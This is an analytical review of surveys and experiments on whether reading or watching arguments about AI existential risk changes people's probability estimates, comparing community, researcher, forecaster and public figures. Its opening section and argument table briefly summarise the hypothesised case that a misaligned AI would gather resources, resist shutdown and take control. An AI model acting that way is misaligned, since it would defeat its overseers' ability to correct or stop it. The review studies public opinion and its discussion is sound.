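# Do arguments about AI risk change people's estimates? The evidence from surveys, talks and courses

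## Which difference in risk estimates needs explaining?

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence think future AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently take control of the world from people. The usual argument starts with the difficulty of giving a machine exactly the goals its makers intend. A highly capable system with slightly wrong goals would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. People might not be able to stop it. Participants in this debate often summarize their view as a risk estimate, popularly called p(doom), which is the probability that AI will cause extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

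Risk estimates vary enormously between people. The AI safety community, meaning the people who work on, study or organise around preventing catastrophic harm from AI, gives much higher estimates than most AI researchers do. Perhaps this is only because the community knows arguments that other people don't. Researchers have tested this idea several times by having outsiders read or watch the arguments, without discussing them in a group, and measuring how much their estimates change. How to interpret the results depends on the size of the gap that needs explaining, which varies a good deal with the groups compared.

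### Who gives which number

The newest figures from inside the community date from February 2026 and come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. The organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and 59 people agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, so even these leaders disagree widely. The organisers warned that their sample probably leans towards people who had already concluded that the risk deserves dedicated work. That is a fair warning, since someone who put the risk at 0.1% would have had little reason to attend. The 11 "concerned" experts in a 2023 adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagreed about AI risk tried to find out why, gave similar estimates. Their median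 was 25% at the start and 20% at the end.

AI researchers give far lower estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues and who took the survey in October 2023. On the most broadly worded question, about AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (the mean is from the table in the 2024 preprint). The mean is about three times the median because most people gave small numbers and a minority gave very large ones. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the estimates of a good part of the field overlap with the lower end of the community's range.

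Some critics suspect that even these numbers are too high. Only 15% of the people the surveyors contacted took part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics also complain that Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, took money from backers of effective altruism, and that this may have influenced the questions. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that has supported campaigns on AI's existential risks. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that let more than 4,000 AI researchers name whatever worried them most, and existential risk did not feature prominently in their answers. That result is still compatible with a median of 5%, because a person can think a disaster has a one-in-twenty chance and name misinformation first. If the critics are right, the gap between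 researchers and the safety community is wider than the survey numbers suggest.

The lowest estimates come from superforecasters, people who have forecast near-term events unusually accurately in tournaments. In 2022 the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues ran a tournament on existential risks. According to a summary by Grace and colleagues, the 88 superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the AI experts gave 3%. Fifteen general specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%. These estimates were for literal extinction, which probably explains some of the gap between the specialists' 4.75% and the 25% at the 2026 summit.

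The public also gives high estimates, so concern about AI risk is not confined to the community that works on it. US adults who had to put a percentage on extinction from AI by 2100 gave an estimated mean of 26% and a median of 15%, according to *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023). (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety, which had published a one-sentence warning about extinction that year.) The public's median was three times the typical researcher's estimate, even though the researchers were asked about a broader outcome. The public's mean in 2023 was 8 percentage points below that of the summit attendees in 2026.

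*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a more recent poll of 3,008 registered US voters, conducted in late May and early June 2026, in which 27% called human extinction from AI likely. This figure is not directly comparable to the 26% from 2023, because it is a share of people rather than an average probability.

There are reasons to doubt that the public's percentages can be taken at face value. When the 2023 survey team had earlier offered respondents a scale of words instead of a percentage, it estimated that 66% of the population would choose "not at all likely". Karger's team found that college graduates answered roughly 5% or one in 15 million, depending on whether they first saw examples of the odds of other rare events. The public is also less alarmed than specialists about smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting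 Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a survey in May and June 2026, the public put 35% on an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Forecasters therefore treat a limited disaster as well over a hundred times likelier than extinction, while the public's estimates for the two differ by about a factor of two. These figures come from different samples in different years, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that many lay respondents use "15%" to mean something like "it could happen".

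The community's estimates therefore differ mainly from those of AI researchers and forecasters. Members of the public already give fairly high estimates and hold them rather loosely, so a shift in their estimates during an experiment may be weak evidence of how a machine-learning researcher whose estimate is 5% would respond.

### What the questions ask about

Each of these groups answered a slightly different question. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. The same problem arose among the summit attendees. One of them put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and did not think disempowerment would necessarily make the future bad.

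The researcher survey gives a rough measure of how much wording matters, because Grace and colleagues randomly gave respondents different versions of the question. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5% and lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4%. A version that asked about human inability to control advanced AI systems causing the same disaster produced a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. These higher estimates are odd, because a disaster through loss of control cannot be more probable than a disaster caused by AI advances in any way. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey treats the answers as robust across versions, which is reasonable at the scale of the whole debate, but a five-point wording effect matters for a study that reports a shift of a few percentage points.

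The conditions attached to a question matter more. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard. They used the researchers' question but told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Somebody who expects governments to step in could consistently answer 50% to that version and 20% to the original. The mean answer before the talk was 50.5%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the added clause may have raised the answers, as may the fact that attendees had chosen to come. Conditions also made a large difference in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, where the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, by 2100, at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

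The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate also dates from 2022, and superforecasters have since raised their forecasts of AI's impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that their average forecast of that impact by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale in nine months. Impact can be good or bad, so the increase does not give a new risk estimate, but it is a reason to treat the old one with some caution.

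### Percentage points and odds

The simplest way to measure a gap or a shift is to subtract. Moving from 5% to 10% and moving from 50% to 55% are both shifts of 5 percentage points. Another natural way is to compare odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The first move slightly more than doubles the odds, from 0.053 to 0.111, while the second raises them from 1 to 1.22.

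Changes in odds measure how persuasive an argument was better than changes in percentage points do. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, people multiply their odds by a factor that reflects the strength of the new evidence. Two people who agree on that strength should use the same factor wherever they start, but their estimates may move by different numbers of percentage points. The table compares each group's median with the 25% from the 2026 summit, without adjusting for differences in wording and date.

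| Group | Median | Percentage points below 25% | Factor by which the odds would have to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2023 | 15% | 10 | 1.9 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 20 | 6.3 |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 3% | 22 | 10.8 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 24.6 | 87 |

Researchers and superforecasters look about equally far from the community in percentage points, but in odds the superforecasters are much farther away. An argument that multiplied both groups' odds by the same factor, and raised the typical researcher's estimate to 25%, would raise the typical superforecaster's to only a little over 2%.

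### Three explanations

Imagine an AI researcher with a risk estimate of 5% who spends some evenings alone with the best case for catastrophe. What should happen?

If exposure explains the gap, researchers who read, watch or hear the arguments should raise their estimates a long way, to near the community's, and keep them there. Researchers have had less exposure than one might expect. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. But lack of exposure can't explain the whole gap. In the 2023 researcher survey, 54% of those who read a summary of one standard argument for concern called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. Many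 researchers evidently accept that the argument identifies a real problem and still give a low estimate.

Group polarization is the tendency of a group that already leans one way to lean further that way after discussion. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory for decades. If it explains the difference, the evenings alone have little effect, and the estimate instead rises later, over months of conversation with colleagues who are also worried.

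Selection (who joins a group, who stays and who answers surveys) can make the group's views differ from other people's even if nobody changes their mind. For example, our researcher at 5% reads the arguments, keeps the same estimate and goes back to work, while another who was already at 30% applies for a job in AI safety. Selection also affects comparison groups. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the domain experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

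The three can operate together. Suppose the arguments leave most readers' estimates unchanged but move one in twenty from 5% to 40%, and those readers are the ones who join the community. The average shift in an experiment would be under 2 percentage points, but everyone in the community could truthfully report that the arguments had changed their mind. The spread of individual changes therefore matters as much as the average. Group polarization and selection both predict a small average shift, so finding one would not distinguish between them. A large and lasting shift would be hard to explain by either.

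### How the studies work

In the simplest design, researchers ask the same people the same question before and after exposing them to the arguments, as Kestin and Soares did at Harvard, with no unexposed group for comparison. This shows whether answers changed, and for whom, but not whether the arguments were responsible. Respondents may give the answer they think the researcher wants (a demand effect) or move towards a number they have just heard from the speaker (anchoring). They may also think more carefully about the question the second time.

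A control group deals with part of this. Field randomly assigned each expert one of four texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. If agreement with a statement about risk rises by 6 points among people who read a warning and by 2 among people who read the neutral article, the estimated effect of the warning is 4 points. Subtracting removes any effect of answering the same question twice. It may not remove demand effects, since only the people who read a warning got an obvious clue about which answer would please the researcher. The study was also small, with 111 people, or fewer than 30 per text on average, so it could reliably detect only large effects. Field also measured agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and a change on that scale can't be converted exactly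 into a change in probability.

Other researchers ask people after the fact whether an article, a course or a conversation changed their view. These self-reports are easy to collect and can cover years of reading that no experiment could reproduce. But they rely on people remembering what they used to think and knowing what changed their minds. People who have since joined a community that respects changing one's mind after reading the arguments have some incentive to remember doing so.

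Finally, researchers can check whether people who know the arguments better are more worried. In Field's sample, the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts, and Grace and colleagues noticed that respondents who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher numbers. Exposure to the arguments could explain both patterns, but selection could explain them equally well, because worried people look for things to read, and most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from a single AI safety fellowship. Before the Harvard talk, attendees who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as those who did not. This doesn't refute the exposure explanation, because people who have barely heard the arguments but attend a weekday evening talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably more worried than most others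 who have barely heard them.

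## How far does one short written argument move a member of the public?

The simplest test of exposure alone is to show people a single paragraph and ask for their risk estimate again. In 2024 Katja Grace, who had led the survey of AI researchers, and Nathan Young tried this on about 570 people. They had just compiled a list of arguments that AI endangers humanity, and they wondered whether the ones they found weakest would also leave other people unmoved. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (AI Impacts, 2024) reports that the results confused them so much that they ran four rounds, the largest with 500 people. They call the poll small and scrappy, and they did not check carefully for errors. It still deserves a close look because they tested a placebo argument and a version with objections attached, and both gave surprising results.

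The participants came through Positly, an online recruitment platform, and in the comments on its post AI Impacts recalled no requirement except being in America. Recruiting this way doesn't make the sample representative, but the participants' starting estimates (mean 24%, median 11%) were not far from the 26% and 15% that the 2023 survey team estimated for US adults.

Each person first said how likely it was that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven short texts, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, and rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5. Finally, they estimated the risk again.

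### What people read

Each of the ten real arguments is a chain of two to four short claims. "Competent non-aligned agents" is the usual case for concern in three premises: people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, people won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and the systems will be competent enough to gain power.

The "second species" argument is an analogy. Humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, AI will in effect be a species that does both better still, and so AI will dominate humans. The "catastrophic tools" argument is that some technologies outside AI would threaten humanity if anyone developed them, and that AI will speed up their development and give more people access to them. This argument doesn't depend on an AI having bad goals.

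The table lists all eleven texts, with the arguments condensed from AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* (2024). The last column shows roughly how well each text raised estimates in the main round.

| Text | Gist | Steps | Effect on estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI could empower some people to create a future that others would find catastrophic | 3 | Top three |
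| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up and spread other dangerous technologies | 4 | Top three |
| Loss of control via speed | Events will move too fast for people to make real choices | 4 | Top three |
| Second species | AI will dominate humans as humans dominate animals | 4 | Middle three |
| Competent non-aligned agents | Capable AI systems with bad goals will take control | 4 | Middle three |
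| Loss of control via inferiority | People will hand most decisions to AI because it decides better | 4 | Middle three |
| Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how AI systems work inside, so powerful ones may do vast unintended harm | 4 | Bottom five |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify kinds of competition that hurt everyone | 2 | Bottom five |
| Large impacts | AI will have very large effects, which tend to bring large risks | 2 | Bottom five |
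| Music (the control) | AI might contribute substantially to music production | – | Third from last |
| Expert opinion | Typical experts put a substantial probability, such as 5%, on extinction or similar | 2 | Last |

### One hundred up, seventy-five down

In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. People who read a real argument raised their estimate by about 1.3 percentage points on average.

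Is 20% against 15% a real difference? A sign test is an easy way to check. It ignores the people who didn't move, ignores how far the others moved, and treats each mover as the toss of a coin. Taking the round as exactly 500 people, 100 went up and 75 went down. If the texts had no overall tendency, about half of the 175 movers would have gone up, and the usual yardstick for how far chance pushes the two counts apart is the square root of their total:

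z = (100 − 75) / √175 ≈ 1.9

Coin tosses would produce an imbalance at least that large, in either direction, about 6% of the time (p ≈ 0.06). This just misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance, but that matters little here because the percentages are rounded. The 20% and 15% could mean 102 people against 73 (p ≈ 0.03) or 98 against 77 (p ≈ 0.11). The texts probably did raise people's estimates a little, but it wouldn't be surprising if they had no effect.

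The effect is small even if it is real. Out of 500 people, 25 more moved up than moved down. A rise from 24% to 25.3% multiplies the odds by about 1.07, and the same factor would raise an AI researcher's estimate from 5% to a little over 5.3%.

The 1.3-point figure is also somewhat imprecise. Some people typed a number, others used a slider, and others clicked a button showing a range such as 5–25%. To compute an average, AI Impacts treated each button as roughly the geometric mean of its range, which is about 2% for the 1–5% button and about 11% for the 5–25% button. A button user whose estimate rose from 4.9% to 5.1% would therefore count as a rise of 9 points, while one whose estimate rose from 6% to 24% would count as no change.

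### What happened when objections followed the argument

Some of the earlier participants saw a few counterarguments listed under the argument they had read. One objection to "competent non-aligned agents" was that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, so someone needs to explain why corporations aren't an existential risk. One listed under "second species" was that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles and have not obviously come to dominate them.

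Of the 40 people who saw objections, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Many of those who lowered their estimate had also called the argument fairly compelling, which was much of what confused Grace and Young at first. They removed the objections in the second and fourth rounds, and estimates went up overall.

The sign test gives z = (21 − 7) / √28 ≈ 2.6, and an exact calculation puts p at about 0.01. The result is clearer with these 40 people than with the 500 in the main round because three quarters of those who changed their estimates moved in the same direction, compared with only 57% in the larger group. It takes a large sample to distinguish a 57% split from an even one.

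A more direct test of the objections compares the two groups. Among people who changed their answer, 57% raised their estimate in the main round and 25% did so in the group that saw objections. Chance would produce a gap that wide only about 0.2% of the time. This is the strongest statistical result from the polls. But Grace and Young did not assign the objections at random within a single round. The groups answered at different times and may have differed in other ways. Of the people who saw objections, 70% changed their answer, twice the share in the main round, and a different mix of answer formats could account for some of that difference.

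If the objections did cause the change, readers may have found them convincing, or they may have inferred from the presence of a list of objections that the argument is disputed, whatever the list contained. I think the second explanation is at least as likely, because readers skim and some of the objections are not very strong. A commenter on the AI Impacts post suggested testing this by following each objection with a reply. If the mere presence of criticism caused the change, the replies might cancel it and leave only the effect of the argument, or they might reverse the direction of the effect again.

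Either way, the result counts somewhat against the idea that outsiders give low estimates only because they haven't heard the arguments. These 40 people were, on balance, less worried at the end than at the start. Hardly anyone outside an experiment hears the case for AI risk in isolation. An AI researcher, for example, can easily hear it from one colleague and the reply from another.

### Could people tell a real argument from a fake one?

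Grace and Young introduced the music text as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, just as they did the other texts. This makes it a better placebo than an ordinary unrelated article, because it gave people the same hint about what the researchers might want to hear. Eight of the ten real arguments did better than the music text at raising estimates, but if all eleven texts had been equally ineffective, the music text would still have landed in the bottom three 27% of the time.

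People rated the control, which said that AI might contribute a lot to music, the third most compelling of the eleven. AI Impacts takes this as a reason to doubt that the public can recognise an argument as better than random noise. But the control's claim was hard to deny in 2024, and people may reasonably have found it compelling without becoming more afraid of AI. The average ratings were also all between 2 and 3, so third place may not mean much.

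The ranking by change in estimates is also sensitive to a few people's answers. If Grace and Young spread 500 people evenly over eleven texts, each text had about 45 readers, of whom about 9 raised their estimates and 7 lowered them. If two of those 9 had lowered their estimates instead, the counts would have been reversed. The ranking is therefore not good evidence that "catastrophic tools" is a better argument than "second species".

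There is some reason to think the order isn't entirely luck. The four texts that Grace and Young considered worst (black boxes, large impacts, multi-agent dynamics and the control) all finished in the bottom five. A random ordering would put them all there about 1.5% of the time. That figure makes the result look a bit stronger than it is, because the post doesn't record a prediction made in advance, but Grace and Young did run the poll because they wanted to compare their own opinions with other people's.

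What they did not expect was for expert opinion to come last. People who want to justify concern about AI risk point to it constantly. A commenter on the AI Impacts post offered an explanation that seems largely right. The text gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, and most respondents had already given a higher number, so they moved down towards it. (The version in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, from August 2024, has "0.4% to 5%", which would pull even harder.)

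People who move toward the experts' figure could be anchoring on it, but they could also be reasoning well. Someone who answers 24% without much thought, and then learns that the typical expert says 5%, should lower their estimate. The same text might well raise the estimate of someone who started at 0.1%. So expert opinion came last mostly because this public started out more worried than the experts, and its ranking is weak evidence of how persuasive experts are.

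### Weak arguments, small doses or noisy answers

These results may mean that the arguments barely work on ordinary people, which is less surprising given the starting estimates. Someone who already puts the risk at 24% has accepted that catastrophe is possible, and a paragraph showing how it could happen gives them little reason to say 40%. A reader complained to AI Impacts that the list of ten arguments blurs the difference between a risk being possible and being likely. Only the argument from expert opinion includes a number.

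An argument can even lower a sensible person's estimate. Someone who assumes there must be a powerful case behind the alarm, and then reads four lines that don't impress them, learns that the case may be weaker than they thought. Spelling out the steps can have a similar effect. A reader who gives each of the three premises of "competent non-aligned agents" a 60% chance, assuming the earlier premises hold, gets 22% for the whole chain, slightly below the 24% average from before anyone read anything. The reader's final estimate should be higher, because there are other routes to disaster, but some readers might stop at 22%.

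A second possibility is that one paragraph is too short to persuade people. The summaries state their premises without defending them. If you think people could work out how to give AI systems good goals, the sentence "humans won't figure out how" gives you no reason to change your mind. The ranking very weakly supports this explanation, since all three of the two-step arguments finished in the bottom five. But they may have done badly because they are vague rather than because they are short, and about 45 readers per argument is too few to rely on the pattern.

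A pilot experiment by Noah C. Wilson gave people slightly more to read. Participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic AI risks, and 79% then reported being more concerned. In Grace and Young's main sample, only 20% raised their estimate. This difference can't show how much the extra reading did, because Wilson's figure is for self-reported change in concern, and a person can feel more concerned about a risk without thinking it any more probable.

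The third reading is that many of the changes are noise. More than a third of the main sample changed their estimate within one short survey, and nearly as many lowered it as raised it. People who used a slider moved more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. One participant's change is hard to attribute to the argument they read. They rated it 4 out of 5 for compellingness but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%, commenting in effect that most people expect AI to turn out well.

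Random noise probably explains most of the individual changes in the main round, but it doesn't explain why objections reversed the direction of movement. If noise raises and lowers equal numbers of estimates, and the arguments lowered nobody's, then up to 15% of the sample raised their estimates by chance and only about 5% did so because of what they read. Some of the people who lowered their estimates may have had good reasons, in which case the arguments moved more than 5% of the sample, some up and some down.

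The average change could also be small even if the argument greatly raised the estimates of a few people, the sort who go on to join the AI safety community. Testing this would require checking whether large rises outnumber large falls like the one from 26% to 0%.

AI Impacts published the individual answers and written comments in a spreadsheet and invited others to analyse them, so anyone can make that check. Researchers could also use the data to test the explanation for expert opinion, which predicts that readers who started above 5% lowered their estimates and readers who started below it raised them. No direct replication seems to have appeared since, and one would need to be much larger than the original. To have an 80% chance of confirming that 20% of readers raise their estimates and 15% lower them, researchers would need about 1,100 people reading real arguments. They would need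 many more to find out which argument works best.

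## How far do news articles, videos and headlines move people?

People are more likely to first encounter the case for AI risk through a well-known scientist on television or a long opinion piece than through a four-line summary. These longer formats leave room to explain why the premises might be true. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of AI risk, tested real media items of this kind in two studies. Participants' estimates rose several times as much as in the AI Impacts polls.

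In the earlier study, Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50, according to Otto's *Paper Summary* (2023). Participants listed the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century and gave a percentage chance of extinction caused by AI. Each group then read or watched one item, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warnings or a 500-word explainer from Vox, and answered the same questions again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In April 2023 the Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items, and the average estimate rose by about 4 to 11 points, depending on the item.

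A rise from 13.5% to 20.3% multiplies the odds by about 1.6. This is only a rough guide to how individuals changed, because it comes from averages. The same factor would take an AI researcher from 5% to just under 8%. Reaching 25%, the figure from the 2026 summit, would take nearly four such increases in the odds, and the fourth article on a subject probably has less effect than the first.

Still, 1.6 is much more than the factor of 1.07 in the AI Impacts polls. The media items were longer, and many of them featured famous people. The Observatory's participants also started lower, at 13.5% instead of 24%. They answered a year or more earlier, and fewer of them had heard the idea. With so many differences between the two projects, it's hard to say which ones mattered.

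### Which items worked best?

The table gives the results from April 2023. The last column is the share of participants who expressed some trust in the outlet.

| Item | Average rise in estimate (points) | Average rise in concern (0–10 scale) | Trust in outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, calling for a shutdown of AI development | 11 | 1.3 | Over 80% |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 9 | 1.3 | Over 80% |
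| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | 9 | 1.5 | Over 80% |
| The Economist on how to stop AI "going rogue" | 8 | 1.5 | Over 80% |
| Fox News video about the White House's response to concerns | 8 | 0.7 | 62% |
| Fox News article about an AI "godfather" who thinks extinction is conceivable | 4 | 0.9 | 55% |
| Time article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | 4 | 1.3 | Over 80% |

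Each group had only 50 people, which is too few to conclude that Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades and is about as pessimistic as anyone, is nearly three times as persuasive as Barten and Yampolskiy. Suppose that individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, which is a guess but a modest one for answers between 0 and 100. Even if all seven groups had seen the same article, the highest and lowest averages would then typically differ by nearly 6 points, compared with the actual gap of 7.

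A few people can also produce most of the rise in a group's average. One participant who goes from 10% to 90% adds 1.6 points to the average of a group of 50. A few people seem to have had this effect in some groups. The CNN item and the Fox News video had high average rises but some of the smallest changes in the median, as one would expect if the arguments moved a minority a lot and left most people roughly where they were. The Observatory suggests that people who trust a channel like Fox News may move a long way while others hardly move.

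The Observatory mainly concludes from the comparison that reputable outlets have more effect. The concern ratings fit this fairly well, since both Fox News items finished at the bottom. The risk estimates don't fit, because the Fox News video did as well as The Economist, and the two weakest items were the Fox News article and one from Time, which most participants trusted. The items also differed in content, and included a clip about a White House response and an essay on why AI might kill everyone. Fox News was the only one of the five outlets that participants trusted much less than the others, so anything else unusual about its two items would look like an effect of trust.

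Across the American items in both studies, longer articles seemed to lead more people to add AI to their list of extinction risks or move it up, and videos showed a weaker trend in the same direction. The "small dose" explanation of the AI Impacts results would predict this. But there were only 14 items in total, and some didn't fit the pattern well. The Washington Post and Salon articles were about the same length, but the Post's had much less effect.

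Georgiadis also found that videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did, which works out at roughly 10 points for the three videos and 5 for the seven articles. The difference was statistically significant, but three of the articles were in Dutch and none of the videos were, so the gap may partly reflect a difference between countries. Videos don't reliably outperform text in other experiments. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a preregistered comparison of formats for research on international relations, found that an AI-generated video did not produce the strongest emotional responses.

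The CNN report about Hawking had especially large effects, which a commenter on Otto's summary credited to Hawking's reputation. Another commenter, Jakub Kraus, pointed out that the CNBC article was also mostly about Hawking and had unremarkable effects. He added that most of the CNN video is an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, and thought Barrat might be a very good speaker. Because each group was given only one item, we can't tell which explanation is right.

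The differences between groups of people are more reliable because they draw on all 500 participants. Women's estimates rose 4.3 points more than men's, and people with a bachelor's degree moved 3 points more than people with other levels of education. AI researchers are mostly men, and many have doctorates, so these results are a small reason to expect their estimates to move less than the average participant's.

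### What would have happened without the articles?

Neither study had a control group, so something other than the media items may have caused part of the 6.8-point rise. That part could be large, because a placebo text about music in the AI Impacts polls had much the same effect as the real arguments.

The Observatory's other measure is even harder to interpret. Georgiadis counted a participant's awareness as increased if, after the item, AI moved up their list of extinction risks or appeared on it for the first time. The share who met this test ranged from 26% to 64% across the groups and averaged 40%. That 38-point range is too large to be luck alone, since ten groups of 50 with the same true rate of 40% would typically span about 21 points. But people who are asked what might wipe out humanity just after watching a video about AI doing so can easily name AI because it is on their mind.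 In a way, it's more surprising that the other 60% didn't move it up, even allowing for the few who had already put it first.

Georgiadis classified individual answers to the percentage question by counting any rise as an effect and any fall as no effect. Vasco Grilo objected to this in the comments. By that rule, the main AI Impacts round would count as having raised awareness in 20% of people, and the 15% who lowered their estimates would be counted as unaffected. The averages are better to rely on because they include the falls.

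Before seeing anything, only 6.9% of the Americans in the earlier study listed AI as one of the three events they thought could cause extinction, yet the average estimate for extinction by AI across all participants was 13.5%. In the comments on Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the post's author explained that many people give a number when asked for one, sometimes a high one, even if they don't see AI as an existential risk, and so the author prefers the list. If that is right, part of the 6.8-point change is movement between two numbers that people had not thought much about.

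### Five headlines and a control group

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments with control groups and many more people. They tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, an online platform that supplies survey participants and that the Observatory had also used. They ran three experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them in advance so that they could not choose afterwards which comparisons to treat as important.

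In each experiment, one group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short lead text. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while the control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Because the texts were so short, the first group read claims that AI might be catastrophic but very little argument for them.

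Afterwards participants rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used several questions:

- **Capability:** how likely it is that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem, on a scale from 1 to 5 and, in June, also from 1 to 10.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years, from 1 to 10.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it occurred, from 1 to 10.

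The existential headlines raised the capability rating for existential risks by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step while the rest don't change. On the ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, a smaller share of the scale. The p-value for that rise was 0.04 before Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they tested and 0.25 afterwards, so this result on its own could easily be due to chance.

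The effect on perceived capability is probably real, since it appeared in two separate experiments and random assignment rules out most other explanations. It is less clear what the effect means for risk estimates, because someone can decide that AI is capable of causing extinction and still think there is a 1% chance that it will. After the February experiment, Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they added separate questions for each.

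The existential headlines also made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, although the June result was not statistically significant after the correction. These rises are about half to two thirds the size of those for existential risk. The headlines may have worked largely by making people a bit more suspicious of AI in general. That could be reasonable, because a reader who has become convinced that people can't control AI has some reason to expect smaller failures too.

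Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent support for the complaint that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In May the headlines seemed to lower the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of 10, a result just short of significance after correction. In June, with more people, the rating rose by 0.11 points. The rated likelihood of immediate harms did not fall in either experiment. Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not automatically distract from present ones.

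People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw. They also rated the *impact* of the two as roughly equal. Presumably few of them believe that the end of humanity would be about as significant as biased algorithms and lost jobs, so they may have given high ratings to everything that sounded bad. If so, their likelihood ratings are somewhat suspect too.

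### A frightening article and a hopeful one

Johanna's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, comes closer to testing the arguments themselves. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles, all of which explained how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe if people misuse it or lose control of it. One article dealt only with the risks, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

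The frightening article raised ratings of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Participants rated the risk on a scale from 1 to 7, and 9% of those who read the frightening article called it "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people compared with 6. Readers of the frightening article were also a third as likely as the control group to call the risk "extremely low". Estimates of the likelihood of an existential catastrophe within five and ten years differed between the groups in the same way.

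The increase at the top of the scale is interesting because a small minority of strongly affected readers would be enough to fill the AI safety community. But an experiment that compares separate groups can't show how much any individual's answer changed. The extra readers who chose 7 might have started at 2 or already been at 6. If they started at 6, the article only made worried people slightly more worried.

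The frightening version worked better, though all three contained the same basic case. In Johanna's analysis, fear itself appears to be the main cause, though its effect was partly offset because readers found the frightening article less credible. But this analysis relies on how people said they felt after reading, and people who already thought the risk was high probably felt more afraid. The hopeful article also contained more information. Someone who learns that researchers have promising ways to reduce a risk should lower their estimate of it, regardless of the article's tone.

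Johanna warns readers to be cautious because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses and was done in only a summer. There was also just one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles might explain the results. A gap as large as 2% versus 9% is unlikely to be due to chance, though it is one of many comparisons Johanna could have singled out.

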